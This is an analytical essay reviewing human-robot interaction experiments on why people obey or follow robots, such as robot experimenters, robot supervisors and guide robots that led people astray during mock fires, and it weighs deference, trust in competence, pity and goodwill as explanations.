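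The robot had no expertise to offer and was never the student's superior. In one group the student and the robot guided each other across a board of tiles as equals, in another the student supervised the robot, and in a third they only talked. Thirteen of 38 people in the equal group complied with the robot's request, as did 10 of 35 supervisors and 12 of 33 people in the group that only talked. These differences could easily be due to chance. Supervisors who refused did so faster than people in the other groups, and those who complied hesitated longer first.

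People who felt more tension after the robot's request were more likely to leave it on. Pity or unease therefore seems a better explanation than deference. The 33% also overstates how many people sided with the robot against the experimenter, because it includes those who said they didn't know what to do. The experimenter told everyone who held back that switching the robot off would not harm it, and they all then switched it off.

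The Manitoba experimenter was also a small Nao robot. If a third of people hesitate to switch a Nao off because it says it is afraid, some of the 46% who renamed files for the Manitoba robot may have been reluctant to disappoint it. People would have pitied Cormier and colleagues' human experimenter less, but that experimenter still had far more influence, so pity can't be the main reason people obey in general. It may matter more when they obey small robots.

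### Giving the same robot a different rank

The most direct way to test the effect of a robot's rank is to vary the rank while keeping the robot the same. Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, did this in one of the earliest experiments on robot coworkers. Participants did a sorting and assembly task with a person, a humanlike robot or a machine-like robot, and the researchers presented this coworker as a subordinate, a peer or a supervisor. People felt more responsible for the task when they worked with the machine-like robot than with the humanlike one, especially when it was their subordinate. This result concerns who people thought should answer for the work, which they can decide without judging the robot's competence.

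Hinds and colleagues also review research on human groups that complicates any experiment on rank. People think someone is more competent when that person has a label such as "leader" or "supervisor", even if the label is arbitrary and the judgment is about something outside that person's field. In the coin-toss experiment, the robot commander might therefore seem more skilled than an adviser with the same record, even though everyone saw the coin toss. Only the ability ratings would show this difference.

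Shane Saunderson and Goldie Nejat found in a 2021 experiment at the University of Toronto that a robot was less persuasive when it was in charge. They had expected rank to make it more persuasive, both by making it seem more able and by making people feel obliged to follow it. Their 32 participants did memory tasks and puzzles that were hard enough to make help attractive. They gave an answer, heard a suggestion from Pepper and then gave a final answer, much as in the drone experiment.

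For half of the participants, Pepper was the experimenter. It called them into the room and invited them to sit down, with no human present. For the others, Saunderson was the experimenter and introduced Pepper as a helper. Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?* reports that the helper was about 60% persuasive with both men and women. The robot in charge was about 25% persuasive with men and 45% with women.

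The researchers distinguish formal authority, which comes from a role, from real authority, which is control over things such as rewards and punishments. The University of Toronto says each participant did the set of tasks twice. Pepper offered participants money for correct answers the first time and fined them for wrong ones the second time. According to Őrsi and colleagues, the superior robot's power to punish backfired and reduced its influence.

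Saunderson offers two explanations. The first is that participants did not accept the robot as a legitimate authority. In his view, legitimacy requires a sense of shared identity and trust that the authority can help achieve a common goal, and most participants had no history with any social robot. That trust is close to a belief in competence, so a robot could lack legitimacy partly because people doubt its ability. The second explanation is that people felt threatened by a robot above them and resisted it to protect their status or autonomy. He points to a review of 70 studies in which men tended to be more defiant towards authority than women, but calls this explanation "a bit speculative".

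The two conditions also differed in more than the robot's rank. A human experimenter, Saunderson, introduced the helper and so vouched for it. Nobody in the room vouched for the robot in charge, and most people were visibly uncomfortable for up to two minutes after they came in. Participants may have followed the helper more because they thought a researcher wouldn't offer them useless help, which would be trust in its competence, or because they wanted to please the researcher. In either case, the helper may have gained more authority from Saunderson than the robot in charge had on its own.

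Each group had only 16 people, and fewer once the researchers separated men from women, so the size of the difference is very uncertain. Only a larger experiment, with a human present in both versions, could show that a robot's rank in itself makes people less willing to take its advice. But the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people automatically defer to a robot in charge.

### Advice on a question of conscience

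The memory tasks had correct answers, so a robot could be good or bad at them. Competence gives a robot much less of an advantage on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who had worked for three months with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and check targets. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 of the cadets and a person for the other 21.

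The cadets then chose among five options for how many soldiers and civilians to sacrifice in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would result in about six million deaths in total, and sacrificing all the civilians about four million. After they chose, their assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose again. Twenty of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their answer (48.8%), as did 10 of the 21 with a human (47.6%).

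The groups were too small to show that the human and the robot were about equally influential. With these results, the human could be 25 percentage points more influential than the robot, or 25 points less. The experiment also had no cadets choose a second time without advice, so some of the changes may just be second thoughts.

In their explanations, several cadets were willing to use the robot as a source of facts but denied that it had any standing on moral questions. One called it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Another wrote, "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness." One cadet with a human assistant called him an idiot, but none in that group questioned whether their adviser was capable of moral reasoning.

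A cadet can therefore think a robot competent at intelligence work and still give its moral advice no special weight. Yet half of the cadets changed their answers after hearing that advice, even though it added no facts to the options, which already listed the deaths. Many said they did so to save more lives. They seem to have accepted the robot's reason, which a person can do without trusting its judgement or feeling bound by its role. Openly deferential explanations, such as just following the assistant's orders, never exceeded 8% of responses. The true share could be higher, because people may prefer to give a moral reason than admit to obeying.

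The assistant then reversed its position and advised the cadets to minimise civilian deaths. Of the 30 who had changed their answer the first time, 28 changed it again. People who deferred to the adviser whatever it recommended would behave this way. But 16 of the 30 ended on exactly their original answer, and the cadets had leaned towards protecting civilians before receiving any advice, so many probably took the second recommendation as permission to return to their own opinion.

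### Orders to work and advice about facts

A robot that orders someone to keep renaming files doesn't have to be right about anything. A participant can obey while thinking the work pointless, and lose only time. But a participant who follows a robot's advice on a memory task out of deference has to give an answer she believes is wrong, which in the Toronto experiment could also cost her money. As with the store robot and the wall plugs, the robot's position had no bearing on whether its suggestion was correct.

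The Toronto participants seem to have treated Pepper's instructions differently from its suggestions. They sat down when it invited them to, worked through the tasks it set, and all stayed to the end. At least to that extent, they accepted it as the experimenter, though they had volunteered for an experiment and might have finished it under anyone. They took its suggestions less often than a helper's.

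Comparisons with humans support the same conclusion. When the aim was to keep people working, a human had more influence than a robot in the Manitoba experiment, the Polish one and both of Haring and colleagues' studies. When the aim was to advise, the robot had about as much influence as the human on the cadets, and more in Zonca and colleagues' length-judging task. Having a human in charge rather than a robot seems to matter more for getting people to work than for changing their answers. These experiments differ in many other ways, so a single experiment that included both kinds of instruction would be better evidence.

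The Manitoba results give little reason to think that participants in the drone experiment were deferring to the robot's authority, because identifying a target was a question with a right answer. If people reacted as they did in Toronto, putting the drone robot in command would have reduced reversals, rather than increasing them as the invented figures for the coin-toss experiment assumed.

A warehouse could provide the missing comparison. Suppose a worker has counted 48 boxes on a pallet, and the robot supervisor tells him to count them again. He may do it even if he is certain he was right, because supervisors decide what work gets done. If he counts 48 again and the robot tells him to sign for 50, its rank gives him no reason to believe there are two more boxes. He might sign because he trusts its sensors more than his own count, or because he thinks the number on the form is up to the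 supervisor.

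## Why people follow robots that have already failed

If the warehouse worker signs for 50 boxes because he trusts the robot's sensors, he should hesitate when he has just watched it miscount two other pallets. If he signs anyway, belief in its competence seems a poor explanation. People who saw the cat feeder fail lost more than half of their trust in it. But in several other experiments, people watched a robot make mistakes and then did what it told them. The paper on the best-known of these experiments suggests that the robot had become an authority figure.

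### A guide robot in a smoky hallway

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a mock fire at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Participants, mostly students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), the robot sometimes led people into the wrong room and went round in a circle twice before reaching the conference room.

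The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants who opened the door saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs.

All 26 people in the main comparison followed the robot. Half of them had seen it go straight to the conference room and half had seen it get lost, as slides by Wagner, in *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, show. News reports give other totals. Ubergizmo (2016) starts from 30 people, of whom the researchers excluded two for unrelated reasons and two stayed in the room. Robinette told R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) that 37 of 42 people had followed the robot. This larger total seems to add 16 people from smaller trials with a worse robot, whose choices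 follow by subtraction:

| Trials | People | Followed the robot | Waited with it | Used the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Smaller trials | 16 | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

In some of the smaller trials, the robot broke down or got stuck. In six trials, it pointed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and most still didn't leave the way they had come in.

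The main comparison cannot show how much the robot's mistakes mattered, because everyone followed it whether or not it had made any. Only 13 people saw it get lost. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow such a robot, a group of 13 would all follow it about 5% of the time. People also follow guide robots readily in general. *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot guided evacuation* (2023) reports later evacuations with 112 people, in which about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

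The fire experiment also did not record a first decision, so following the robot did not count as a reversal. Wagner's slides note that few participants noticed the exit sign. Participants who never thought of leaving by the other doorway had no opinion of their own to give up. Participants also gave the emergency low scores for realism, and anyone who suspected that the fire was fake risked little by following the robot.

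### Where the "authority figure" came from

According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's announcement, the researchers "surmise" that the robot may have become an authority figure, which people were more likely to trust under time pressure. They proposed this explanation after the result surprised them, as they had expected people to abandon a robot that got lost. They did not test it by varying the robot's authority.

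In the same announcement, Wagner, one of the researchers, offers a different explanation, saying that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they really do and never make mistakes. In *Overtrust in the Robotic Age* (2018), Wagner, Borenstein and Howard again suggest that people might assume a robot has knowledge, which would be trust in its competence. The words on the robot's side fit both explanations, since they gave it an official job and also implied that somebody had built it to know the way out.

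### Orange juice on a plant

*Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes a non-emergency experiment in a house at the University of Hertfordshire. Forty people pretended to visit a friend for lunch, but the friend was out and a robot received them. The robot worked correctly for some participants, but for others it carried out the wrong selection when given instructions and sometimes moved in the wrong direction.

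The robot then asked participants to do four odd things: throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant, pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe, and log in with a password it gave them. People rated the faulty robot as less reliable and trustworthy than the working one, but they were about as willing to do what it asked. The participants in the fire experiment may not have cared about the robot's mistakes, but these participants thought less of the robot for its faults and still complied.

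However, the faults may have had little to do with the requests. A robot that drives the wrong way could still have correct information about whether the friend wants the letters. Participants might have assumed that it was passing on the friend's wishes. If so, they were relying on its information about the household or deferring to the friend.

Compliance also depended on whether participants could undo the effects of a request. Someone who obeys a robot only because of its role should care little about this, so at least some participants were considering what they had been asked to do.

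### What participants said about their reasons

Washburn, Shrestha and colleagues (2022) write in *Exploring Human Compliance Toward a Package Delivery Robot* that 27 of the 40 participants in the Hertfordshire experiment poured the juice and that none cited the robot's authority as a reason. This suggests that deference is a poor explanation, but it doesn't settle the question.

Salem and colleagues' companion paper, *Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (2015), makes this harder to accept. The researchers asked participants to explain their decisions in their own words and sorted the answers into overlapping categories. Twenty-six of the 40 gave answers classed as "autopilot mode", which meant taking orders or blindly following instructions. One wrote, "I felt that I had to follow the robot's instructions." That comes close to describing deference, though it doesn't use the word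 "authority". A few participants mentioned Milgram's experiments, and some regarded the robot as an extension of the researcher.

These answers are not good evidence for deference either. The autopilot category combines people who felt bound by an instruction with people who hadn't thought about it. "I was following instructions" may also be an excuse for having thrown away a friend's post. Eight people referred to being in an experiment or said they would not normally have acted as they did, and the true number could be higher because the researchers didn't ask about this directly. One participant cited competence instead, expecting a robot "to always give me the right answer".

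Self-reports like these can show that a motive probably exists, but they are much less useful for estimating how many people had it. If nobody asked about a motive, its absence from the reports is weak evidence that people didn't have it.

### Following a lost robot towards danger

Researchers at the University of California, Merced, ran the largest of these experiments and published it in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026. About 300 students wore virtual-reality headsets and toured a building with a robot. According to a Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (Hong, 2026), the robot took two wrong turns and admitted its mistakes. A simulated fire or shooting then began. In the fire, a device around each student's neck gave off the smell of smoke and a heater blew warm air at them. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass.

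The robot announced an emergency and told the students to follow it. Fifty-nine per cent followed it towards the flames or gunfire, passing safe exits or hiding places on the way. The share who followed was 69% with a humanlike robot and 49% with the other robot. When the robot powered down instead of giving directions, every student escaped or hid.

Comparison with that last group shows that the robot's directions caused the other students to walk into danger. The 2016 experiment could not establish this because it had no comparison group. The difference between the two robots is also fairly clear. If each guided about 100 students, the true gap is probably between 7 and 33 percentage points.

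Holbrook and colleagues published a plan for the shooting scenario in 2023. Before the emergency, the robot would let participants explore a first building freely and tell them they could use any exit they saw. This was meant to keep them from following the robot just because they thought the simulation required it. In the second building, participants would see other people escaping through nearby exits while the robot led them towards a distant one near the gunman.

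Under the plan, participants would rate how likeable, intelligent and alive the robot seemed, once in the first building and again after its wrong turns, seconds before the shooting began. This avoids a weakness of the drone experiment, which asked for ratings only afterwards. Participants would not rate their own ability to find a way out. Neither the plan nor the drone experiment included a question about whether participants felt obliged to follow. Hong reports that students who liked the robot were more likely to follow it, but gives no result for perceived intelligence.

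### Whether virtual evacuations resemble real ones

None of the students whose robot powered down went to look at the danger. This suggests that people who follow a robot into a virtual fire don't do so out of curiosity, even though they know the fire cannot burn them.

A preregistered study, whose researchers fixed their plans in advance, gives more direct evidence. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* compares people in a real building with people in a virtual copy of it. In both, participants followed a robot to a room and read an article until a fire alarm sounded. The robot then tried to lead them past familiar exits to a distant one. The two groups were very similar in which exit they chose, how long they took and how much they trusted the robot.

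This supports using virtual reality to study how people respond to a guide robot and an alarm. It doesn't establish that 59% of people would follow a robot towards real flames, because an alarm alone gives people no visible reason to think the robot's route is dangerous.

Less immersive simulations may be a poorer guide to how people behave in emergencies. Before the 2016 fire experiment, the Georgia Tech researchers ran evacuations in which people saw the building only on a computer screen, and these people did lose trust in a robot that had made mistakes. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, also used virtual mazes to study how a robot's performance affects people's decision to use it. Wagner concludes in his slides that virtual tests may not capture how emergencies feel.

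### Whether a wrong turn should count against an escape route

A person can reasonably excuse a robot's failure at one task when it moves on to another. Finding a meeting room and finding a fire exit both involve navigation, but a visitor might suppose that engineers programmed the emergency routes separately and checked them more carefully.

Even if an evacuee thinks that finding the way and choosing a safe exit depend on the same skill, a wrong turn need not change her decision to follow the robot. Suppose she starts out 90% sure that the robot is a good guide. A good guide takes a wrong turn on one trip in ten and picks a safe exit 95% of the time, while a poor one takes a wrong turn on every second trip and picks a safe exit half the time. After a wrong turn on one trip, she should be 64% sure that the robot is good, and after wrong turns on two trips, she should be 26% sure. Even then,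 the exit it picks has about a 62% chance of being safe. If she thinks she has only a 50% chance of getting out through the smoke the way she came in, she should still follow the robot.

This could explain the 2016 result without any deference. It works less well for the 2026 study, at least where students could see other people escaping through a nearby exit, because that exit was a better option than a 62% chance.

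People seem to react when a robot fails at the task in hand. In the 2016 experiment, participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency itself. Washburn and colleagues had students in a university library follow a delivery robot, which stopped at an emergency exit. All three people who saw it nudge the door thought it was malfunctioning. *Effects of Task-Dependent Robot Errors on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) tested this directly by having a robot fail at either a related or an unrelated task before people worked with it. The results leaned towards greater trust after the unrelated failure, but only nine people took part.

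*Who Should I Believe?* (2025) examined how people respond when a home healthcare robot contradicts their memory. Many participants who suspected a malfunction or outside interference were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation, which is harder to explain by belief in its competence. The paper suggests that accepting instructions is easier than questioning them. People might therefore comply to save effort, without believing the robot is competent or feeling bound by its role.

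### What difference an admission makes

An admission of error could lower trust in a robot by confirming that it got something wrong, or raise trust by suggesting that it can detect its own mistakes. In one of the Georgia Tech simulations, a robot that had taken a roundabout route could say, "I had trouble seeing the room, but I fixed my camera." People who believed this had a reason to expect better directions next time.

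In one comparison from these simulations, reported in Wagner's slides, about 23% of people trusted the robot when it made amends early, and about 70% did when it made amends just before they had to choose an exit. If people were only updating their estimate of the robot's ability, they should have given the same statement about the same weight at either point. Perhaps they had forgotten the early statement by the time they needed it.

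The UC Merced robot admitted its mistakes before the emergency, which was the less effective time to do so in the simulations. But the 2023 plan has no group whose robot made no mistakes, and none whose robot made mistakes without admitting them. The 59% therefore cannot show whether the wrong turns made people less likely to follow the robot, or whether the admissions reversed that effect.

### Stress and exits that nobody noticed

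The UC Merced researchers think that extreme stress narrows people's attention and strengthens their urge to rely on others. A frightened person may focus on the robot and walk past an exit without noticing it.

Washburn and colleagues found some signs that an engaging robot draws attention away from its surroundings, even in a quiet library. Their robot led students to a spot beside an emergency exit, and the students were asked afterwards whether they had noticed the door. They had noticed it in 6 of 14 trials when the robot only beeped, and in none of 6 when it talked. The difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.11, calculated from these counts).

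Stress cannot be the whole explanation, because the students whose robot powered down faced the same emergencies and all found safety. If narrowed attention made the others miss the exits, they must have been attending to the robot. Stress also doesn't explain why people at an imaginary lunch poured juice on a plant at a robot's request.

Holbrook and colleagues could check this with the headsets, which they planned to use to record where people looked. We learn little about deference from a student who never looked at the nearer exit, and much more from one who looked straight at it and then followed the robot past it.

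### Deferring to the guide

A guide's job is to decide the route, so people might follow a guide robot because of its role, as the accountant followed the fire warden, whether or not they trust its sense of direction. This would explain why past mistakes made so little difference, since a robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting is still the guide.

However, none of these experiments compared a guide with an equally knowledgeable robot that had some other job. The role also can't easily explain why the humanlike robot in the 2026 experiment attracted 20 percentage points more followers than the other robot, since both were guides and gave the same instruction. Deference might partly explain why people followed both robots, or the humanlike robot might have seemed more entitled to take charge.

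### Goodwill towards the robot

The link between liking and following suggests that people may also follow a robot because they like it, though a robot's friendliness doesn't mean it knows the way out. Manor and colleagues' attentive dog likewise kept its influence despite a poor record. The UC Merced researchers warn that treating a fallible machine as a well-meaning companion is dangerous.

People do things for robots despite serious doubts. Wagner's slides describe an experiment by Booth and colleagues in which a robot asked students to let it into a secure building. Of the 15 students who said afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in. The robot had no authority over them, and they can hardly have trusted its competence. However, holding a door for a robot is a small favour compared with following one towards gunfire.

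The ratings in the 2023 plan could help separate goodwill from competence if the researchers used likeability and intelligence together to predict who followed, as suggested for the drone experiment. If the intelligence ratings hardly fell after the wrong turns, the students had excused the mistakes, and their trust could still have been based on competence. If the ratings fell sharply but did not predict who followed, competence would be a weak explanation.

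It would have been most useful to ask the students, just before the alarm, whether they or the robot would be better at finding a safe exit. If a student had chosen herself, then looked at the nearer exit and followed the robot past it, belief in the robot's competence would be very hard to accept as the explanation. Randomly giving the robot a guide's job or an unrelated one, as in the coin-toss design, would then show whether students like her were deferring to its role.
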